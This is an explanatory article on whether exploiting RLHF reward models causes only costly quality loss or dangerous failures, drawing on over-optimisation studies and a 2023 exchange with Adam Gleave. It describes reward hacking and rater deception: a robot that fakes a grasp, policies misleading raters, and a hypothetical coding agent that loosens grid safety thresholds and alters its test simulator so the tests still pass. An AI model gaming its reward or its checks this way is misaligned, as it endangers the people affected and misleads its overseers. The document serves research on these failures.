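# Whether Exploiting Reward Models Leads to Dangerous or Merely Costly Failures

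## What a reward model is and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule. For example, no program can check whether a summary is fair or an explanation clear. People can, but they are slow and have to be paid. In RLHF, people called raters judge a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the policy, the model that produces the answers or takes the actions, to score well on the reward model's predictions. The developers of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat all used RLHF.

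A reward model makes errors, and training tends to produce a policy that exploits them. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the policy's answers will grow longer whether or not the extra length helps readers. Almost everyone agrees that this happens, but researchers disagree about where it leads. Some regard it as a quality defect that costs developers money, which gives them a strong incentive to fix it. Others think the same process can produce systems that deceive the people who check them, harm users or act against their developers. The two sides have sometimes used the same words for different failures, so it helps to look first at where errors can enter the process.

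### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of the process. It describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, was turned into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The later stages all started from this model.

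The second stage built the reward model, from about 33,000 prompts. For a given prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is one comparison. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. To connect these numbers to the comparisons, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. On that model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

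$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Put the other way round, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small:

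$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking. The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 3 does not by itself mean "good" (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the contractors' own answers to 0). The formula also has no term for truth, so an accurate answer earns a higher score than an inaccurate one only to the extent that contractors noticed the difference and cared about it.

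The reward models predicted contractors' choices roughly as well as one contractor predicts another. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models were right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose data they had learned from, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose data they had never seen. But most of the comparisons were between answers from imitation models, with only some from policies that had already trained against a reward model. The last stage produces answers from such policies, and high accuracy on imitation models' answers is weak evidence of accuracy on those.

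In that last stage the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to raise the scores. The 31,000 prompts in this stage came with no human labels at all; the reward model did all the judging. The core of the objective is:

$$\text{maximise}\quad E\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

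where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the same probability for the imitation model (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage). The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from where it began. An answer that the policy gives 100 times as often as the imitation model did costs $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while the quality that developers care about falls. (Some of their models had a further term, which kept performance on standard language benchmarks from slipping.)

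A little algebra shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Maximising the objective over all possible policies, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

so that, for any two answers A and B, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. Real training only approximates this. Still, the formula makes plain that a large $\beta$ damps every difference in score, deserved or not. An answer with a score two points too high gains exactly as much as an answer that is two points better.

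### Three rewards and one answer

So far, "reward" has meant the number the reward model outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are ordinarily all called "reward".

The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. Developers instead collect the raters' judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, typically from individuals in a hurry. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The policy trains against the training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, which is a cheap automatic substitute for the raters and usually a reward model. For a programming task, Wen and colleagues took $R^*$ to be whether a program passed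 every test for the problem, $R^{\text{human}}$ to be whether a student judged it correct within ten minutes, and $R^{\text{train}}$ to be whether it passed the two simplest tests.

In a made-up case, a tenant gives an AI system a forty-page lease and asks whether she can leave after six months. Clause 14 lets either party end the lease with two months' notice, but clause 22 suspends clause 14 for the first year. The correct one-line answer is "No, because of clause 22." The policy instead writes four orderly paragraphs in which it quotes clause 14 accurately, concludes that she may leave, and never mentions clause 22.

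Suppose experts with time to read the whole lease would prefer this answer to the correct one only 5% of the time, by mistake. Raters with three minutes look up clause 14, find the quotation accurate, and prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time. The reward model has learned from its data that quotations and tidy paragraphs are associated with approval, and it overestimates how often raters will prefer the wrong answer, predicting 88%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each percentage into a lead in score, which the formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta$ at 0.5, converts into a change in the policy's behaviour.

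| Quantity | Source of the judgement | Preference for the wrong answer | Lead in score | What training would do to its odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^*$ | Experts without a time limit | 5% | −2.9 | Divide them by 361 |
| $R^{\text{human}}$ | Raters with three minutes | 60% | +0.4 | Multiply them by 2.25 |
| $R^{\text{train}}$ | The reward model | 88% | +2.0 | Multiply them by 55 |

Two separate errors raise the odds of the wrong answer. The raters favor that answer, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would more than double the odds. The reward model's overestimate then multiplies the odds by a further factor of about 24. More comparisons from the same raters under the same conditions would shrink the overestimate but would not change the raters' bias.

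The three quantities often move together, and RLHF would be useless if they did not. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which measures $R^{\text{human}}$. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where an answer should use only the information in the prompt. This second result comes much closer to measuring $R^*$.

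### Three ways for RLHF to fail

The disagreement over how much these errors matter came out clearly in an online exchange in 2023. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, had published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda built on the claim that all current machine-learning systems are open to adversarial attack, that is, to inputs chosen to make them err. A reward model is such a system, and the policy it trains is under constant pressure to find such inputs. A commenter objected that this was no great danger for RLHF. Adam Gleave, an author of the post, replied by sorting the possible failures of RLHF into three kinds:

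- (a) The raters reward the wrong thing, for instance because the policy has fooled them.
- (b) The reward model fails to predict the raters' judgement, and so rewards something that they would not have.
- (c) Training produces a policy that is capable enough to be dangerous and that pursues something other than the reward.

Rater error, the first kind, is the gap between $R^*$ and $R^{\text{human}}$, and it can occur without anyone being fooled. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers really cared about. A contractor who faithfully followed the training instructions could therefore have rewarded an answer that the same contractor would have marked down under the evaluation instructions.

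Prediction error, the second kind, is the gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$. In the lease example it is the jump from 60% to 88%.

The third kind could arise even if all three rewards agreed perfectly. Training selects for behaviour on the training prompts, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour there. A policy might give good answers because that is its learned goal, or because good answers serve some other goal that it will pursue differently once circumstances change. Researchers call it mesa-optimisation when a trained model itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

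Gleave found all three kinds plausible and saw no specific reason to rank prediction error far below the other two. The sceptic did see a reason, which was that prediction error would only lower the quality of the output. Much of the later argument depends on this disagreement, and the three-way split helps in following it, although a single output can belong to two kinds at once, as the wrong answer about the lease does. Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect such overlap. Since $R^{\text{train}}$ comes from $R^{\text{human}}$, it has some of the same weaknesses, and a policy that exploits a shared weakness in the reward model also exploits it in the raters.

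The two errors are easy to confuse, as a well-known example shows. A robot trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Although this can be described as tricking the reward model, the pose also fooled the people who judged the grasp, so a reward model that scored it highly was predicting their judgments correctly. The fault lay in the camera angle, which kept the raters from seeing that the robot wasn't holding the object.

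### What "reward hacking" refers to

The two participants soon found that they were using "reward hacking" in nearly opposite ways. The sceptic typically kept the term for rater error, and called prediction error "poor reward model sample efficiency". Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, so on this view a policy that exploits the reward model means only that the reward model needs more human comparisons. The sceptic used "reward hacking" mainly for a still narrower set of cases, in which people judge the outcome of an action and the system tampers with the sensors they see it through.

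Gleave would not have counted rater error as reward hacking, because in his view the reward model *is* the reward as far as the learning algorithm is concerned. He saw a policy that misleads raters as corrupting the reward model's training data, not hacking the reward. He wondered whether the two of them were talking past each other on other points too.

Both usages are coherent, but they give the same claim different meanings. "Reward hacking is dangerous" means that AI systems fooling people is dangerous in the sceptic's usage, and that reward models mispredicting people is dangerous in Gleave's. An experiment could support the first claim and have no bearing on the second.

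A formal definition exists, and it sides with neither. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of a pair of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the first function and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

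$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom at 1 each and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy, though incomplete, never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner. A small change in the owner's values can make an unhackable pair hackable. A reward that counts all three rooms equally is unhackable if the owner values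 them at 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 3, since the robot would choose the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 to the owner) over the kitchen (worth 3).

With $R^{\text{train}}$ as the first function and $R^*$ as the second, the definition covers both rater error and prediction error, because it applies whatever the reason the two functions differ. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering with sensors or with the stored reward as a special case. They prove that, over the set of all policies that can choose at random among actions, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Any realistic reward model is therefore hackable, but this means only that some switch of policy would raise the score and lower the true reward. The loss may be small, and training may never find that switch. Skalse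 and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation, which a KL penalty is meant to provide.

More specific names avoid most of the confusion. Reward-model hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the true reward. Rater deception means producing bad outputs that the raters themselves, not just the reward model, judge to be good. Reward hacking is the broader category, which also includes exploits of coded tests, AI judges and other graders. All three terms apply regardless of how much harm results.

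### Costly failures and dangerous ones

A costly failure wastes money or lowers quality, and people can notice it and undo it. A dangerous failure seriously harms people or causes irreversible damage, and the most extreme case is loss of control over AI systems. One can classify a failure by how severe the harm is, whether anyone notices it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the system works to cause it.

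Padded answers are a clear example of a merely costly failure. A user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and gets six paragraphs, only one of which contains the answer. This has happened in real training runs. Wen and colleagues cite a model that was trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes and came to write long answers of lower quality. Padding wastes some reading time and computing, but users see it at once, and developers can retrain the policy or go back to an earlier version. Training makes long answers more probable without anything in the system needing to aim at length. Across millions of users, the total waste may be considerable.

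The padding is harmless partly because a person reads the answer before anything else happens. Wen and colleagues call exploiting $R^{\text{train}}$ alone less harmful than exploiting $R^{\text{human}}$ because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. This works less well for a policy that sends payments or deletes files, where even an obvious failure can be dangerous because people may notice it only after the damage is done.

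Suppose a man on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks which painkiller to use for his back. The policy recommends ibuprofen at the usual dose, advises him to take it with food, and says that a few days of the combination are safe. But ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, which could be fatal. The rest of the answer is sound, which makes the error harder to see. A rater without medical training would probably approve it, and the patient asked because he did not know the answer. If he bleeds, his doctors may never hear about the advice. Developers who learn of the error can retrain the policy, but that would not undo the harm to him.

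So the failure is dangerous whether or not the system worked to bring it about, and the text of the answer cannot show which is the case. Raters may have approved of reassuring answers, and training may have made reassurance more likely without the policy representing that this particular reassurance is false. Or the policy may represent that the combination is risky and have learned to choose wording that keeps raters from finding out. The patient faces the same risk in both cases, but the two policies need different fixes. Better medical data would probably fix the first, while the second might respond to the same data by moving its errors to another topic that the raters cannot check.

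## Why exploiting a reward model usually just lowers quality

The bad advice about warfarin was dangerous because raters would have approved it. The sceptic in the 2023 exchange with Adam Gleave took failures of that kind seriously, but expected prediction error to cause "somewhat lower production" and nothing worse. The argument has three premises:

- Exploits produce poor outputs, as opposed to capable misbehaviour.
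- Exploits appear early in the development of AI, because finding them takes no clever model.
- Exploits cost developers money, so developers will fix them for commercial reasons.

The sceptic also assumed that developers keep collecting human judgements while the policy trains. Even the sceptic thought that long training against a fixed reward model was "probably hopeless" unless a strong penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

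The other two premises hardly matter if exploits only produce poor outputs, however capable the policy becomes. But if a more capable policy could find worse exploits, it matters a great deal whether developers have fixed the reward model by then.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Most of the evidence about poor outputs comes from work on over-optimisation. Measuring over-optimisation requires checking true quality at many points during training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the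 results. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

The gold model stands in for the raters here, so the experiment isolates prediction error. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out rater error.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, as for InstructGPT. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Best-of-$n$ changes nothing inside the policy, but it does change which answers come out, so one can measure its distance from the starting model by the same KL divergence:

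$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues worked with the square root, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, which is about 2.4 in this case. They found that two simple curves describe the gold score $R$ at distance $d$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

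Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model's answers average 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gains and $\beta$ controls the later losses. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ at $d = 2$ is $2 \times (1 - 0.2) = 1.6$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, then falls back to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$. At that point the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond it they are worse. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the model was steadily improving.

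The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently because a logarithm grows slowly. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at $d \approx 2.7$, with a gold score of about 1.4, and returns to zero at $d \approx 7.4$. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further before producing the same gain or loss. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing them.

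Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and have no derivation from first principles. But they settled on the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ points of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to a change in the answers. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the proxy's training data. Optimisation then leads to answers far longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the proxy still rewards extra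 length even though it no longer improves quality.

This is good evidence for the sceptic's first premise. The curves rise and then fall, and the fall is a loss of answer quality. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so held up better. A developer who occasionally checks the answers with people can stop near the peak and keep most of the gain. But Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, so the experiment could not have shown that kind of failure, and they advise caution in extrapolating the curves to systems capable of it.

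### What over-optimised text looks like

The most common symptom is padding. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Another is the stock phrase. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Asked which bus goes to the airport, a policy trained with such a reward model might name the bus but apologise several times for no reason. Apologies presumably went along with good answers in the training data, perhaps because polite corrections often contain them. The paper also gives some reason to think that software could detect such text. In a small comparison, the policy's internal activations on over-optimised responses differed markedly from those on normal ones.

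With enough optimisation, the text can become unreadable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites 2020 work on summarisation in which reward models gave high scores to gibberish. To invent an example, a forum post by a woman whose brother wants a loan might be summarised as "brother wants cash again??? family trust issue urgent advise lend or not pls". This includes most of the relevant words, and a reward model that has learned to detect them may base its score on little else.

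None of these systems looks dangerous. But the collection is a biased sample because it includes only exploits that somebody noticed. An exploit that left the text fluent and plausible would be much less likely to be included.

### Whether exploits appear early

The evidence here mostly favours the sceptic. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same proxy. The smaller policy exploited the proxy as readily as the larger one. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through its data.

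FAR AI found something similar in the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. By exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play, the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This does not mean that every exploit appears early. Two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both policies were small by present standards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, predicted that reward hacking would become more severe as reward functions grew more complicated and agents acted over longer periods. An agent that can write files and run programs can exploit its reward in ways that a model writing summaries cannot. Developers may well see apologies and padding in their first training run and other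 exploits only years later.

### Whether developers fix them

Padded and garbled answers annoy customers, so developers have good reason to get rid of them. It is less clear how well the available fixes work.

In the 2023 exchange, the sceptic thought that direct preference optimisation (DPO) should remove the problem for ordinary RLHF, because it trains a policy directly on the raters' comparisons and leaves no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in an implicit form, and suggested repeating the study by Gao and colleagues on DPO. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported such a test, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted DPO and related methods well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. This means Gleave was right,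 at least if GPT-4 is a fair judge.

In the same experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may even have become worse. Removing one crude feature evidently left others to exploit. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did, which is a more encouraging result for the sceptic.

Developers can also buy more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured what the money gets them. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the peak, the best gold score that any amount of optimisation reached. It grew roughly as

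$$\text{peak gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants that they fitted. This is very slow growth. If $a$ were zero, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the peak by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (it explained 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%), so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly, at 57%.

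Aouad and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model, true quality follows a bell curve, and developers pick answers using what the comparisons have taught them. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting model. Here $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the braces is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, a larger $K$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation, so developers should let $K$ grow only as fast as the logarithm of their data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human raters or with policies that actually train. They worked with best-of-$n$ and with a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal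 training.

These results suggest that most of the money goes on containing the problem. The cheapest remedy is to stop optimizing sooner, which leaves the reward model's errors in place. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping sooner. It made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve quality at any given KL distance, though they caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

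This is enough for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot. It is less clear that it would be enough for a company that wants a system to outperform people, a case Gleave described in the exchange. The starting model has learned from human text and is harmless, but it can't do much that humans can't. Surpassing them takes far more reinforcement learning, and fresh human judgements for all of it cost too much, so the developers keep using the reward model after it stops being reliable. Commercial pressure then discourages them from stopping at the peak. The sceptic's third premise holds where developers can see the loss and can do without further gains.

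### A theorem with an alarming name

The KL penalty gives little protection if a policy can exploit its reward model badly while staying close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether this can happen depends on how rare very large errors are in the reward model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

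Write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if large values, though rare, do not become rare exponentially fast. Formally, for every $t > 0$,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty$$

If this fails, the error is light-tailed. The bell curve has light tails, while financial returns have heavy ones.

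Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model except that, a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time, it gives a "jackpot" answer that the reward model overrates enormously. If the starting model gives such answers with probability $q$, the policy's KL divergence from it is about $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$. The table shows this divergence for three policies, each of which gains 10 points in average score from its jackpots. In the heavy-tailed column, the chance that the reward model overrates an answer from the starting model by more than $x$ is $x^{-3}$; in the light-tailed column it is $e^{-x}$.

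| How often the policy gives a jackpot | Error in the jackpot's score | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 100 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 9.95 |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1 answer in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by occasionally producing outputs with extremely high reward, while barely diverging from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. If utility is light-tailed, such a policy's average utility ends up no higher than the starting model's. When the error is light-tailed, rare outputs can no longer raise the average reward this much with so little divergence. If error and utility are also independent,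 and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's utility without bound.

"Catastrophic" thus means that optimisation achieves nothing. The developers have wasted the money they spent on the training run, but this is far from a disaster, because they still have, in effect, the model they started with, plus a few absurd answers.

That reassurance, though, also depends on utility being light-tailed in the bad direction. If a few possible outputs were immensely harmful, the arithmetic of the table would apply to harm too, and a policy could be very close to a safe one yet much worse on average. This seems far-fetched for a chatbot but is harder to dismiss for a system that moves money or runs machinery.

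To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. For the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 texts from an ordinary chat model, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They then searched directly for token sequences that would score highly. Outputting the best of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models may have different tails.

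Kwa and colleagues think Gao and colleagues could see quality fall even with light tails because the assumption of independence fails. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, and makes random errors only on middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. Yet an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error in its favor, because superb answers are rarer than such errors. Developers who selected for ever higher scores would therefore still get middling answers.

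Capping the reward could prevent the heavy-tailed problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that, if a system that trades shares has a capped reward for profit and loss, it might have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one. A fix for a failure that merely wastes money could therefore make a much larger loss more likely.

### Incompetence as a safeguard

FAR AI concedes much of the sceptic's case in its post. It describes a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. The reward model also mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block repeatedly if somebody has put a certain sequence of stickers on the road signs. A car trained on this reward will circle the block when the stickers are present, which makes the passenger late and annoyed but doesn't hurt anyone.

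Circling scores three times as much as arriving, which is a gross error, but the car is harmless because the penalty for crashing is intact. If the stickers had instead made a crash worth 3 points, an error of the same size could kill someone. So a reward model can be badly wrong about most things and still be safe, as long as it is right about the few outcomes that do serious harm. The post similarly argues that a guarantee against catastrophic mistakes would be enough, even if exploits remained where little is at stake.

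FAR AI conceded that most exploited systems fail because they have misunderstood something. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that call for careful counting. A system this confused is unlikely to endanger humanity, and FAR AI did not expect AI systems to cause a catastrophe as a direct result of being exploitable.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also grant that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually patch the objective. But they argue that if failures stay small because agents are incompetent, greater competence should remove that protection. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. An untrained agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it does no harm.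 A superintelligent one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

"Catastrophic" has a stronger meaning here than in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. It means doing worse than a safety threshold, which can be as high as the value people would have had if the agent had done nothing useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward function that keeps a fully capable agent above that threshold must contain a huge amount of information about what people want. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one is likely to be achievable.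 For the coding agent, they guess that this is terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. Designers can patch any particular loophole, but there are too many to list in advance.

The conditions are demanding. The agent must know its environment and find the policy with the highest possible reward, and the reward must depend only on outcomes and stay fixed. The main theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise from some outcomes to others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters, and Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the requirement would still be enormous. They also prove that an imperfect reward can improve on the starting point if the agent is constrained enough, for instance by a penalty that keeps it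 near a safe policy. These results show that the benign record is what one would expect from weak systems whether or not strong ones would be safe, but they do not show that present-day RLHF is close to catastrophe.

FAR AI's reply to the incompetence argument is that when a policy exploits a reward model, the incompetent system is the reward model, which only produces scores. The policy trained on those scores may be very capable. FAR AI's main worry was that such a policy would be misaligned because the reward model that graded it was exploitable. Better technology may not remove this weakness in time. FAR AI's post gave openly subjective estimates of a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms the world and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

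In the exchange, Gleave explained how the harm might arise by picturing training as a path through the space of possible programs. If developers only reward good behaviour, the path may lead to a capable system that still shares their goals. If an error in the reward model leads them to reward bad behaviour, they may strengthen a part of the system that works against them. When they notice and penalise the behaviour, training might remove that part or teach it to hide better. The sceptic considered the possible side effects of reward-model hacking and found none that seemed seriously dangerous.

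The studies of over-optimisation cannot settle this, because they did not test what else a policy learns from being rewarded for bad answers. Gao and colleagues, and those who followed them, measured how good the answers were on the task at hand. For Gleave's worry to come true, a policy would have to learn something more general than an exploit such as apologising too much. It would have to learn, for example, a readiness to mislead whatever is grading it, and that readiness would have to survive later correction.

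## How new human feedback corrects exploits, and when it comes too late

In the over-optimisation experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while policies were trained against it. Developers can instead collect online feedback (new human judgements of the current policy's outputs) and refit the reward model during training. If raters can recognise an exploit, it then lasts only until they see it and mark it down.

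### How the loop works

Suppose the policy that apologises too much was trained with a reward model that predicts raters will choose an apologetic answer over a plain one 82% of the time, a lead of 1.5 in score. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of the apologetic answer by about 20, and apologies soon fill the policy's output. The developers send pairs of these outputs to raters, who find the apologies irritating and choose the plain answer 90% of the time. A reward model that fits these new choices scores the apologetic answer 2.2 points lower than the plain one. Ideal training against this reward model divides the odds of apologising by 81, compared with the starting model. The policy stops apologising, but further training increases whatever else the new reward model overrates.

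The new comparisons are useful because they come from the policy's own outputs, where training has just exposed an error in the reward model. Comparisons that developers collected in advance may contain nothing like those outputs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a coverage problem that limits how much a policy can learn from a fixed dataset.

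### Why a fragile reward model might only need more labels

The sceptic in the 2023 exchange concluded from this loop that a reward model needs to be right only on average, about the answers the current policy gives, until the next batch of labels arrives. Each batch allows a little more optimisation. On this view, exploitable errors in a reward model make training less sample-efficient but do no other harm, because developers can reach the same policy by buying more labels.

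Gleave agreed that because developers release the policy, not the reward model, the reward model's errors matter only if they have pushed the policy toward bad behavior. But he thought current reward models were not reliable enough even on answers similar to those the current policy gives.

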